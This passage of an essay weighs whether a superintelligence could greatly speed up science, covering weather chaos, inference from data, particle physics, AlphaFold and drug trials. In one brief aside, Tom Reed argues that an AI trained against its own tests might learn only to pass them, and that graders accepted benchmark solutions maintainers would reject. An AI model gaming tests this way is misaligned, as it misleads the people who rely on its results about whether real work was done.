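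The fullest reply is Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, which argues that real tasks seldom need an exact answer to the hardest possible case. For example, programs have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a tour of 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the best possible length. Chess and Go are also computationally hard in their general forms, but machines beat the best human players without solving either game, because they only had to approximate better than their opponents. Similarly, in protein folding, one of Naam's examples, AlphaFold learned to predict the structures of proteins that occur in nature without solving the general problem.

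Gwern is right about most practical problems, but his reply works less well where good approximations require a lot of computation, as they do for band gaps. One commenter in the discussion of *Complexity No Bar to AI* on the forum LessWrong reasonably argues that complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty, especially when it measures how hard a typical case is to approximate.

For some problems an approximate answer is worthless. A nearly correct key, for example, doesn't open an encrypted file. An ordinary computer that tried every possible 256-bit key, erasing one bit for each at Landauer's minimum energy, would need the sun's whole output for more than 10^22 years. But as Gwern notes, America's National Security Agency usually gets at secrets in other ways, such as stealing keys or tampering with computers while they are being shipped. Someone looking for a material for a green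 LED can also change the problem. A quick calculation might eliminate nine tenths of the candidates and a more accurate one most of the rest, though a laboratory would still have to make and measure the last few.

### Chaos and the weather

If a forecaster's first measurement of a chaotic system is wrong by δ, the error after time t is about δe^(λt), where λ is the rate of growth. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ, which happens at

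T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

The length of a useful forecast grows only with the logarithm of measurement accuracy, so better measurements extend it very little. The error doubles every (ln 2)/λ, so measurements a thousand times as accurate extend the forecast by about ten doubling times, since 2^10 is roughly 1,000, and measurements a million times as accurate extend it by about twenty. Errors in large weather patterns double in about a day, so by this formula instruments a thousand times as accurate would add about ten days.

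The real atmosphere is probably even harder to predict. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features grow much faster than errors in large ones, then spread to the larger features. An error in a single cloud can double within minutes or hours, so removing it extends the forecast by only about that long. Correcting errors at ever smaller scales adds less time at each step, and the gains add up to a finite total. On this theory, even near-perfect measurements would not allow a forecast beyond about two weeks. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, using the term more strictly than most people do.

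Present forecasts haven't reached that limit. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, estimate that small-scale errors start to dominate once measurement uncertainty falls to 10 to 20 per cent of today's level. Until then, better measurements should keep improving forecasts roughly in line with the formula.

AI has improved weather forecasts without better measurements. The best AI models are trained on about 40 years of weather records, and on many measures they beat physics-based models while using a tiny fraction of the computation. By one earlier estimate, forecasting from past data alone would take 10^30 years of records. That estimate was for a crude method that looks for the past day most similar to today, and the success of the AI models shows that the limits of one method may not apply to others.

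But these models do not behave like the atmosphere in every respect. Selz and Craig ran a physics-based model and an AI model called Pangu-Weather from almost identical starting conditions, with differences a thousand times smaller than present uncertainties. In the physics-based model, the differences grew explosively for the first few hours. In Pangu-Weather, they grew as slowly as large differences do, and after three days the spread between the forecasts, measured by wind energy, was about 100,000 times smaller than in the physics-based model. Selz and Craig took this as a fault in the AI model, whose results, taken at face value, implied that weather has no limit of predictability.

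*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026) repeated the experiment with newer AI models, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed fast early error growth, but it came from numerical noise and in some cases depended on which kind of processor ran the model.

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) suggests that the two-week limit on weather forecasting may be wrong. Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast, an AI weather model, from 732 starting times in 2020. For each one, they compared the forecast with the weather that followed and repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. The adjustments were no larger than ordinary measurement errors, but they lowered the average squared error at ten days by 86 per cent. In a smaller set of 61 cases, the forecasts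 remained useful for 27.5 days and retained some detectable skill for 33 days.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting conditions required knowing the outcome. The adjustments also partly compensated for errors in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim fed the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, the four-day forecast error fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast.

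They argue that the improvement is still mostly too orderly to be an artefact of the software. On average, the adjustments strengthen the circulation of air in the tropics, which fits evidence from weather balloons that the standard records underestimate it. They also point out that they could adjust only 1.6 per cent as many numbers as they had to match. That is still around ten million numbers for each forecast, which leaves a lot of room to encode a known outcome. To extend the adjustments beyond 14 days, they also had to store the starting conditions with more than the usual seven or so significant digits, which is far more precise than any weather-station thermometer.

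*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the most convincing explanation of why AI weather models lack the butterfly effect. The records used for training leave out small, fast features such as individual clouds. A model can therefore learn the average influence of clouds on large weather systems without following each cloud, and so avoid the errors that following them would introduce.

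They tested this on a simplified system of equations whose true behaviour they could calculate. An AI model given only the large, slow variables made about a seventh of the error of one given all the variables, but the second model showed something much like the butterfly effect. The official versions of Pangu-Weather differ in a similar way. The version that forecasts in 24-hour steps is useful for 9.3 days, while the version that uses one-hour steps behaves more like a physics-based model and is useful for only two days.

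This makes slow error growth inside an AI model poor evidence about the atmosphere. In the simplified system, errors grew about eight times more slowly in the successful model than in the system itself. Vonich and Hakim have better evidence because they compared their forecasts with real weather, but settling the matter would require forecasts made in advance. AI models also have trouble with long runs. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine models for a simulated year and found that some became unstable, drifted or lost the seasonal cycle.

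Even if Vonich and Hakim are right, the limit on forecasting large weather patterns only moves from about two weeks to about a month. A superintelligence could still forecast that January will be colder than July and give very good estimates of the probability of rain, but it could not say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon next year.

### Controlling a system instead of predicting it

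A common reply is that an intelligent agent doesn't need to predict a chaotic system that it can control. Gwern's essay quotes a proposal, attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, to predict stable processes and control unstable ones. Engineers routinely control unstable systems. For example, some fighter aircraft are so unstable that no pilot could keep them in the air unaided, so a computer measures their motion many times a second and moves the control surfaces to correct it. The computer only has to predict their motion until its next correction, which is too soon for errors to grow much.

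Control of this kind needs sensors, effectors and enough speed to correct errors before they grow too large. These requirements are easy to meet for an aircraft, but controlling the atmosphere would take an enormous amount of equipment, because even one storm releases far more energy than any machine could oppose directly. Using chaos to steer the storm with a tiny, well-timed push would require knowing the state of the air to within less than the size of the push, since otherwise unmeasured gusts of the same size would swamp it. Small pushes therefore run into the same measurement problem as long forecasts.

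It is often easier to choose a predictable design than to predict how a complicated one will behave. The transistors in a computer are all slightly different and noisy, but each circuit pushes its output back towards a clear 0 or 1, so small errors shrink at every step instead of growing. Warehouse robots that navigate badly can follow lines on the floor. An engineer who can't calculate how one material will behave can often use a more predictable one. A superintelligence would probably be very good at finding such designs, so chaos and complexity would limit its engineering much less than its forecasting.

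This option is unavailable when an existing system has to stay as it is. Nobody can swap the climate for a simpler one or rival governments for more predictable ones, and a new drug has to work in the bodies patients already have.

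## How much can be worked out from existing data

When a system has to stay as it is, someone has to find out how it works. A better reasoner might need fewer new observations to do that, because people may already have recorded the answer without noticing it. People disagree sharply about how much can be worked out from existing data.

### Three frames of a falling apple

The boldest claim comes from *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, each encoding one bit. After a month and a half the flickering stops, and the four million bits form a picture. Two more pictures arrive at ten-year intervals. By the third, physicists have a theory of the senders' universe that needs almost no further correction, even though its physics differs from their own.

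Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in what he saw. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. The theory would be a serious hypothesis, though perhaps not its favourite. Two frames give the apple's speed, and a third shows that the speed is changing. An essay on the website Read the Sequences, which collects his writing, describes the later steps. The machine would generalise from the acceleration to Newton's laws, then notice that Newton's gravity acts instantly across empty space. It would look for a theory without that feature and decide that general relativity was "worth testing".

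One bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question, can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. Thirty halvings reduce a billion equally likely hypotheses to about one, since 2^30 is roughly a billion. In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky calculates that singling out one of a hundred million hypotheses takes 27 bits. A 20-bit test, which lets through only one false theory in a million, would still leave about a hundred wrong ones. He concludes that Einstein must already have had enough evidence to single out the right equations when he first thought of them, years before anyone tested them on an eclipse. Yudkowsky thinks Einstein probably had far more evidence than a perfect reasoner would have needed to be confident of them.

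An uncompressed colour frame of a million pixels holds 24 million bits, so three frames look like far more than enough. But only bits that bear on the question count. The evidence that an observation D gives for hypothesis A over hypothesis B, measured in bits, is

log₂ [P(D | A) / P(D | B)]

where P(D | A) is the probability of seeing D if A is true. If D is equally likely under both hypotheses, the ratio is 1 and the evidence is zero bits. Millions of pixels recording an apple's colour don't help anyone choose between two theories of gravity. Yudkowsky states this condition himself, so the dispute is about what the frames contain.

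titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, argues that they contain very little about gravity. They show an apple accelerating downwards, but they would look the same if the ground exerted a constant force on everything, or if the camera were in an accelerating spaceship. (General relativity itself implies that nobody in a small closed room could tell the spaceship from real gravity.) To reach Newton's law, the machine would have to suppose that an object some 10^25 times heavier than anything in view was somewhere out of the picture. More frames hardly help, because once twenty of them have established a constant acceleration, the next adds almost nothing.

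The effects that would settle the question are also far too small to see. Gravity between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would move each about a nanometre in ten seconds. titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, but a webcam could not detect either movement, and a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder than this attraction. Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in the 1790s, but he needed a lead ball of about 160 kilograms and an enclosure to keep out draughts. Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. Mercury's orbit shifts by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and astronomers needed very long telescope records to notice. titotal also tricked readers by using computer graphics for the pictures of the apple and the grass, made by software that contained neither theory.

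How much this weakens Yudkowsky's claim depends on what "inventing a hypothesis" means. A mind with unlimited computing power could list every short set of equations, and the list would include general relativity before the mind saw any frames of the apple. For the claim to be interesting, the frames would have to move the theory well up the list, and titotal is right that they hardly do. A defender could say the theory starts near the top because it is mathematically natural, but then the frames contribute very little.

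*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist who has worked at Google Brain, objects that a mind can't reach an answer at once, even when the data contain it. It has to build its conclusions in sequence, as a child has to learn to multiply before learning about powers. A machine that seemed to skip steps would need knowledge from another source, perhaps from its designers. The post doesn't estimate how many steps it would take to discover gravity, and admits that the number might be small.

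One commenter cited AlphaZero in reply, a DeepMind system that started with only the rules of chess and Go, rediscovered centuries of human theory and became better than any human player. The post's author answered that millions of practice games are a lot of processing. That is true, but a fast machine can do that processing in an afternoon. AlphaZero needed no outside observations because the rules of chess determine everything that happens on the board. Nobody has an equally complete and usable set of rules for a cell or a company.

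So the critics are right that even a huge quantity of data can contain nothing about a particular question, and then only a new observation will help. But Yudkowsky's broader point still holds, because humans may infer far less from data than is possible. titotal agrees that an AI given all the experimental results could have found the known laws much faster than people did. A real superintelligence would also start with far more than three frames, since it would have most of the scientific literature. Amodei gives CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, as an example of how long people can overlook what is in that literature. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. They spent some of that time on experiments to find out what CRISPR did, so slow thinking explains only part of the delay.

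### Chollet's upper bound

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks there is much less room for improvement. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he treated intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its existing knowledge and new experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. In posts from March 2026, which the economist Noah Smith quotes in an essay republished by Asia Times, Chollet argued that this efficiency has an upper bound. He compared increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than making a tower taller, because a ball that is already very round can't get much rounder. He accepts that machines will also have more speed and memory, but thinks people can get most of those benefits from external tools.

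A guessing game illustrates the bound. If someone picks one of a billion objects at random, even the best possible player needs about 30 yes-or-no questions on average to find it, and a careless player might need 60. If good scientists take 40 questions where 30 would do, Chollet is right and a superintelligence would save only a quarter of the observations. If they take 30,000, Yudkowsky is right. The bound doesn't settle which of them is closer to the truth, and the posts Smith quotes include no measurements.

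How much can be worked out from existing data probably varies a lot between tasks. Smith also quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think trained people are already close to the limit of how accurately elections can be forecast, because most of the remaining error is due to chance. AI weather models, by contrast, produced better forecasts from the same measurements.

Smith suspects that nature has many regularities too diffuse for a person to grasp, which he calls "cloud laws". He gives the example of language, where researchers spent decades looking for simple rules with little success, but AI models learned to write fluently from examples. If biology or economics has similar regularities, even a large team of clever people would miss them, because its members can only pass on what they can explain. This is speculative, but the example of language is hard to reconcile with the idea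 that people and their tools are already near the limit of what can be worked out from existing data in every field.

### Fewer experiments, or no data at all

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more practical argument in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that even a very fast mind would sometimes have to wait for results, but argue that more thinking can often replace a test. A good reasoner may realise that old observations already contain the answer, or find a quicker test that is just as reliable. It can run several tests at once and separate the mixed results afterwards. It can also skip the test by building a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true.

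The supplement's evidence is a comparison between software and space probes. Testing a change to a program costs almost nothing, so programmers release software that half works and fix whatever breaks. Launching a probe is so expensive that engineers plan for years, try to get everything right the first time, and include instruments that they can repurpose from Earth. Humans evidently run far fewer trials when each one is expensive.

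This shows that people can use thought to replace some trials, but it is weaker evidence of how many trials thought can replace. Engineers can design a probe so carefully because they already know the laws of motion and have tested the parts on the ground. Most probes are also sent to collect observations that nobody could have worked out from existing data.

The supplement also discusses the eclipse of 1919, when astronomers measured how much the sun bends starlight and confirmed general relativity. It argues that the eight-year wait for this test did not hold physics back, because the theory already explained Mercury's orbit. The eight years must start in 1911, when Einstein predicted only about half the correct bending. He corrected the figure in 1915 by completing his theory, without eclipse data, which supports the supplement's argument. But anyone who trusted his reasoning in 1911 would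 have accepted the wrong figure.

*The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), an essay by Tom Reed, argues that for most tasks there are no existing observations to reinterpret. Reed disputes the idea that AI could improve itself inside a data centre until it was superintelligent at everything. He thinks AI gets good at what it can practise, and that the internet mostly contains descriptions of tasks instead of records of people doing them. Learning to run a company from such text is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary without any games. Programming is the main exception, because a program is itself text. A more efficient learner would not solve the problem, because even a thousandfold improvement in efficiency is useless without relevant data.

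Reed doesn't think simulation can fill the gap either. Customers reveal what they want by choosing between real products, so the information isn't available before the product exists. An AI that trained against its own tests might only learn to pass them. He reports that on one programming benchmark, the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

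Reed warns that his claims are "bombastic" and that part of his argument is a guess. "Zero" is too strong for many of his examples. A person who has never negotiated with a militia can still draw on history, psychology and other negotiations, and a superintelligence could presumably do this better. Reed also accepts that the missing data will accumulate as companies use AI in more kinds of work, so his argument is about delay. It still limits the supplement's case. Robots can learn to move in simulation because programmers understand the mechanics well enough to write the simulator, but nobody can write one for preferences that buyers haven't yet revealed.

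### Particle physics

In July 2012, physicists at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, announced that they had found the Higgs boson. It was the last undiscovered particle in the Standard Model, the equations that describe the 25 known elementary particles. Wolchover (2026), in *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?*, recounts that many physicists had expected the LHC to find more. In 1981 the theorist Edward Witten proposed that particles slightly heavier than the Higgs would explain why its mass is so far below the scale of quantum gravity. The LHC should have been able to produce these particles, but it has not found any.

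Some of the best theorists alive reasoned ahead of the data, as Einstein had, but the particles they predicted weren't there. A commenter on *Einstein's Arrogance* says that most theorists think they are right and most are wrong, so Einstein may have been partly lucky.

Many rival theories now put new particles out of the LHC's reach. These particles could be up to a million billion times heavier than anything the LHC can produce directly. The theories predict almost the same collisions as the Standard Model, so the ratio in the formula above is close to 1 and each collision gives almost zero bits of evidence. Simulated collisions don't help either. The physics blog 4 gravitons explains that training a machine to reproduce simulations without an experiment tells physicists nothing new.

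Better analysis can still extract more from recorded collisions. AI now sorts the debris more accurately than physicists' hand-written programs, and Mark Thomson of CERN, in a report reposted on Slashdot, calls the gains "very, very, very big improvements". Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of collisions, so an analysis that halves the error helps as much as quadrupling the data. The existing records might even contain signs of unknown low-mass particles. So far, though, results have matched the Standard Model more closely as they have become more precise.

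Jared Kaplan, a former physicist who co-founded Anthropic, told Wolchover that AI had about a 50 per cent chance of mostly replacing theoretical physicists within two or three years. AI might find a theory that explained the 25 known elementary particles so neatly that physicists needed little new evidence to believe it. Otherwise it would add to the surplus of theories, and physicists would need a new collider to choose between them. CERN wants to build one 91 kilometres around, but its member countries won't formally approve it before 2028.

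### AlphaFold

Unlike particle physicists, DeepMind had the data it needed to build AlphaFold. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and laboratories had spent decades measuring the shapes that particular chains fold into. From 1971 they deposited the results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, and DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 of them.

AlphaFold also used large databases of sequences from proteins whose shapes nobody had measured. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often accompanies a matching mutation in the other, so comparing related proteins gives clues to their shape. DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, over a thousand for every measured structure in the training set. A prediction is less reliable than a measurement, but it can often save a biologist months of work.

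The supplement is therefore right that better inference can replace experiments on a very large scale for protein structures. But the case also fits Reed's argument, because the archive held examples of the task itself, with the correct answers. A better learner might have needed fewer examples. If a tenth had been enough, it could have succeeded perhaps twenty years sooner, in the early 2000s, when the archive held about 17,000 structures, though it would have had far fewer sequences to compare. It could not have learned from the archive in 1970, and calculating the shapes from physics instead would have run into the same computational demands that make electrons in solids so hard to simulate.

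For most questions in medicine, such as what a new drug does to an ageing liver over ten years, the necessary data do not exist, and someone would have to collect them first.

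## Research that waits on living things: biology and medicine

Drug development is the best-measured case of research that needs new data from living things. It usually starts with a target, most often a protein that seems to contribute to a disease. Chemists screen large collections of molecules for "hits" that act on the target. They develop the best hits into "leads", then alter these until one is potent, reaches the right part of the body and isn't obviously toxic. Preclinical tests on cells and animals come next.

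Trials in people usually have three phases. In Phase I a company gives the drug to a few dozen volunteers, mainly to check that it is safe. In Phase II it tests the drug on perhaps a few hundred patients to look for signs that it works, and in Phase III it compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands. The company then applies for approval to a regulator, such as America's Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

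The durations below, and the success rates for stages before trials begin, are estimates made at the drug company Eli Lilly and come from *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul, Mytelka and Dunwiddie, 2010). The later success rates come from *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) and cover almost 11,000 programmes between 2014 and 2023.

| Stage | Years | Projects that go on to the next stage |
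|---|---|---|
| From target to hit | 1 | 80% |
| From hit to lead | 1.5 | 75% |
| Improving the lead | 2 | 85% |
| Preclinical tests | 1 | 69% |
| Phase I | 1.5 | 47.3% |
| Phase II | 2.5 | 28.0% |
| Phase III | 2.5 | 55.0% |
| Regulator's review and launch | 1.5 | 91.8% |

A successful drug therefore takes about 13.5 years, and only about one project in 42 succeeds. Of the drugs that enter trials, 6.7 per cent win approval, though estimates of this rate vary a good deal. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) gives 13.8 per cent for 2000 to 2015. The table also excludes the time spent finding a target, which can take decades of academic research.

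### If discovery took no time

The first three stages take 4.5 of the 13.5 years. If a superintelligence could do them instantly, a drug would still take nine years, making the process 1.5 times as fast. The gain might be smaller, because trials have become slower since 2010. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) reports that clinical development took ten years in 2025, compared with eight in the table. Instant discovery would then cut the total from 15.5 years to 11, making the process 1.4 times as fast.

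Suppose better predictions also halved the failures in each of the three phases. The success rates would rise to about 74, 64 and 78 per cent, and 34 per cent of the drugs entering trials would win approval instead of 6.7 per cent, so the same number of candidates would produce five times as many medicines. But each medicine would still take as long as before to get through its trials.

Fewer failures would bring a first treatment sooner if researchers had to learn from each failure before designing the next drug. In the extreme case, they would work on one drug at a time for a given disease. Ignoring failures before Phase I, they would need 15 attempts on average at present success rates. Most attempts end early, so each would take about 8.6 years on average, including discovery, and the first approved drug would arrive after about 129 years. Instant discovery would cut that to 62 years.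 Halving the failures as well, through better prediction, would cut it to 18, because researchers would need only three attempts. Real companies try many drugs at once, which shortens all these figures, but in this example better prediction saves more time than instant discovery.

### What the waiting consists of

A good part of the ten years in trials has little to do with biology. Enrolling patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 a year earlier, according to an article in Applied Clinical Trials by an executive of IQVIA, a company that runs trials. IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) reports that gaps between one trial and the next added about 17 months, and the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that they had since grown by another three months. Companies spend these gaps analysing results, deciding whether to continue and preparing the next trial.

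The fastest well-documented case is Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. Chinese scientists released the virus's genome around 10 January 2020, and by 13 January Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled the vaccine's sequence. The FDA authorised the vaccine for emergency use on 18 December, 340 days later.

| Step in 2020 | Days | Time the body needed |
|---|---|---|
| Making and checking the first batch, preparing a trial (13 January to 16 March) | 63 | Almost none |
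| Early trials and preparation for the main one (16 March to 27 July) | 133 | About 42: two doses 28 days apart, then two weeks for the immune response |
| Main trial (27 July to 30 November) | 126 | About 88: two doses, then two months of watching for side effects |
| FDA review (30 November to 18 December) | 18 | None |

On this count, biology accounts for a little over four of the eleven months, and part of that time depended on a judgement by regulators. The FDA wanted at least half the volunteers to have two months of follow-up because most serious side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks, but it could have chosen a shorter or longer period. The other seven months went on manufacturing, choosing a dose, recruiting 30,000 people, analysing data and review. Recruitment took 87 days, although early volunteers were getting their second doses while later ones signed up.

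The main trial also depended on participants catching the disease. By the final analysis, 196 had caught it, 185 of whom had received the placebo. If the epidemic had faded that autumn, Moderna would have waited longer or recruited more people, however good its vaccine was.

*Global Trends in R&D* (2021) found that COVID-19 vaccines took an average of seven months from the first trial to emergency authorisation, compared with a median of nine years and four months for vaccines approved in the previous five years. The COVID-19 vaccines were faster because governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, companies overlapped steps that they normally take in turn, and infections were plentiful. Ordinary vaccines can't count on all of this, but the comparison suggests that much of the usual delay comes from money and organisation rather than biology.

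Amodei's view that two months would have been enough for the mRNA vaccines is harder to defend. Giving Moderna's two doses and waiting for the immune response takes six weeks. That leaves less than three weeks to recruit participants, wait for enough of them to catch the virus, and review the results, with no time for the two months of safety follow-up. Regulators could have chosen to accept less evidence, but that would have put healthy people at more risk.

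Faster thinking could hardly have helped after 13 January, since designing the vaccine had taken only days. It might have helped more in the years before, during the research that made such a quick design possible. Work on MERS, a related virus, had shown how to hold the key protein in the right shape, and other researchers had spent decades making mRNA usable as a medicine.

### Amodei's forecast

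Amodei expects most of the acceleration to come in those earlier years. He predicts that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He estimates that more than half of the progress in biology comes from major discoveries made about once a year. Most of these are techniques for measuring living things or altering them precisely, such as CRISPR. He thinks such discoveries could be made at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers.

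He has three reasons. A tiny number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which points to skill rather than luck. Many of the discoveries came years after they first became possible. Many also came from cheap projects that few people thought promising, so a shortage of money can't have been the main obstacle.

The evidence is suggestive, though each point has another explanation. A scientist with one famous discovery attracts better students and bigger grants, which make a second more likely. We remember the cheap projects that worked and forget the ones that didn't. Amodei himself blames some of the delay in late discoveries on a lack of support from other scientists, which the mRNA pioneer Katalin Karikó faced. Better ideas don't automatically win that support.

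He imagines AI as a "virtual biologist" that plans experiments and directs laboratory robots or human assistants, as well as analysing existing data. He also thinks that most major discoveries don't depend on one another, so thousands of artificial biologists could pursue many at once. But because each discovery would still require experiments that take time, he is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, though he is open to a thousand years' worth in five to ten.

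The medical part of Amodei's forecast depends on trials becoming much shorter. At the pace of 2025, a drug that entered Phase I on the day his "country of geniuses" appeared would reach the market at the end of the forecast's ten years, and any drug invented later would arrive too late. He expects a delay of about one year per drug instead, because he thinks AI will produce drugs that work much better.

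### Would better drugs make trials faster?

Ruxandra Teslo, a genomics researcher who campaigns for faster trials, argues in the 2026 essay *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that a drug's chance of success should not be confused with the time its trial takes. A company that is sure of its drug must still recruit patients, ship vials and wait for the outcome the regulator wants to see.

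Her best example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones, mostly in older women. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, a rat with its ovaries removed, and 83.7 per cent of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with about 58 per cent for all diseases. Yet only two drugs are in late-stage development. Fractures are rare even in high-risk patients, so a Phase III trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Companies mostly stopped investing, although the drugs were likely to work.

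But Amodei's argument is about how well a drug works as well as how likely it is to work, and the size of the benefit matters enormously. If h is the rate of fractures among treated patients divided by the rate among the rest, a standard trial with two equal groups needs roughly

31 / (ln h)²

fractures to detect the difference. A drug that prevents a fifth of fractures (h = 0.8) needs about 630, and one that prevents four fifths (h = 0.2) needs only about 12. Suppose 2 per cent of the comparison group break a bone each year. A trial of the weaker drug with 12,000 patients would then take about three years, close to what Teslo describes. The stronger drug would need 1,000 patients for one year.

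So Amodei is right that a trial could quickly show that a drug works, provided the drug is much better than what patients already take. But the formula doesn't account for harm. A company must give a drug to about 30,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one person in 10,000. And a side effect that takes five years to develop won't appear in a one-year trial of any size. A regulator could approve the drug anyway and watch for problems afterwards, but it would have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

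Trials can also use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that predicts the outcome patients care about, such as bone density in place of fractures. Surrogates shorten trials, which makes research more attractive to investors. Teslo cites a 2015 study which found that blood cancers attracted 112 per cent more private research money than solid tumours. The FDA nearly always accepts surrogates for blood cancers, but accepts them about half the time for solid tumours. AI might be good at finding new surrogates, but getting bone density officially accepted took 12 years. Teslo blames three non-scientific problems for the delay: scattered data, weak funding, and a slow, opaque procedure.

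Some of the waiting is for permission. In Australia, an ethics committee can approve most early trials and the sponsor only has to notify the regulator, whereas American companies also need to go through the FDA. Teslo reports that Australian trials start about twice as fast, though this comes from informal interviews. A superintelligence could draft the paperwork in seconds, but American companies would still need the FDA's review.

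Teslo's objection is strongest for ageing. To prove that a drug extends healthy life, a company may have to follow people for decades. Amodei agrees that research on ageing needs a faster way to learn, and hopes that AI will build cell and animal models, or simulations, that predict what happens in people. Researchers would need human data to build and check those models, so at least the first round of learning would take as long as human trials.

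### Scannell and predictive validity

The quality of such models is also Jack Scannell's main concern. In 2012 he coined the term "Eroom's Law" (Moore's law spelled backwards) to describe how the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research halved roughly every nine years from 1950 to 2010, a total fall of about a hundredfold. He told Lubroth in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that the figure has been flat since then. DNA sequencing, protein analysis and computational drug design all improved enormously during the decline, so anyone who expects AI to raise output has to explain why it will succeed where those tools didn't.

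Scannell's own explanation is mainly about predictive validity, or how well results in a model, such as a mouse or a dish of cells, match results in patients. About 90 per cent of drugs that enter trials fail, and nearly all of them had looked good in animals or cells. He calculated that raising the correlation between a model's results and patients' results by 0.1 can help as much as screening a hundred times as many molecules.

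A simple version of the mathematics shows why. If the scores and the true quality of the molecules follow bell curves, the highest-scoring of N molecules has an expected quality of

ρ × m(N)

where ρ is the correlation and m(N) is the expected highest score, in standard deviations above the average. For 10,000 molecules m is 3.85, and for a million it is only 4.86. Screening a million with a correlation of 0.4 therefore gives 1.94, and screening 10,000 with a correlation of 0.5 gives 1.93. A faster AI attached to a poor model mostly increases N. In Scannell's words, it increases "the number of wrong answers you can generate per second".

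This argument is about where to apply intelligence, and a superintelligence could presumably follow the advice, perhaps by inventing better models or noticing which existing ones are worthless. Scannell is enthusiastic about a few companies that start with realistic human biology and then use AI to get more out of it. But he calls the wilder forecasts "preposterous", because he thinks progress depends on economic, regulatory and practical changes happening together. He runs a biotech company himself and describes his view of other firms as partly guesswork.

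In osteoporosis, the good rat model raised the success rate, as he would predict, but the cost of the trials still drove investors away, which supports Teslo's point.

### AI in the laboratory

AI has made the most visible progress at the start of the research process, where researchers look for ideas. In February 2025 Google announced its AI co-scientist, a group of cooperating AI agents that propose and criticise hypotheses. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a mechanism of gene transfer* (Penadés, Gottweis et al., 2025) describes a test of it on a problem that José Penadés's team at Imperial College London had studied for about a decade. The team wanted to know how certain parasitic pieces of DNA spread between many species of bacteria. It had found, but not yet published, that they make their own shells and attach them to tails from various viruses, and that the tails let the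 DNA into different bacteria. Within two days the system ranked the same explanation first.

New Scientist then pointed out, in *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?* (2025), that the system had received a 2023 paper by the same team that already described the theft of tails. The system still had to work out that the DNA could use tails from viruses outside its own cell, which the team had at first assumed it couldn't do. Making that connection was useful, and the team had missed it for some time. But comparing the system's two days with the team's ten years is misleading, because the team's experiments over those years had produced the clues the system connected.

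The enzyme system that Anthropic announced in September 2026 has led to a similar argument. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents running Anthropic's model Claude searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and selected 20 for a closer look, work that would have taken an expert weeks or months. One agent noticed a string of short DNA repeats beside two genes in viruses that infect bacteria, a pattern that resembles CRISPR. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that biologists already knew of the enzyme itself. Anthropic claims that Claude was the first to recognise the wider system, which the company calls ART.

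Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, questions whether Claude made the discovery by its own reasoning or with some help from his team's work. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched its work. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek!* adds that the team had studied the system for four years without publishing its results. Anthropic replies that it knows of no earlier publication describing ART, that Claude did not train on what users typed, and that its biologists have no access to records of it. Outsiders can't easily check either account.

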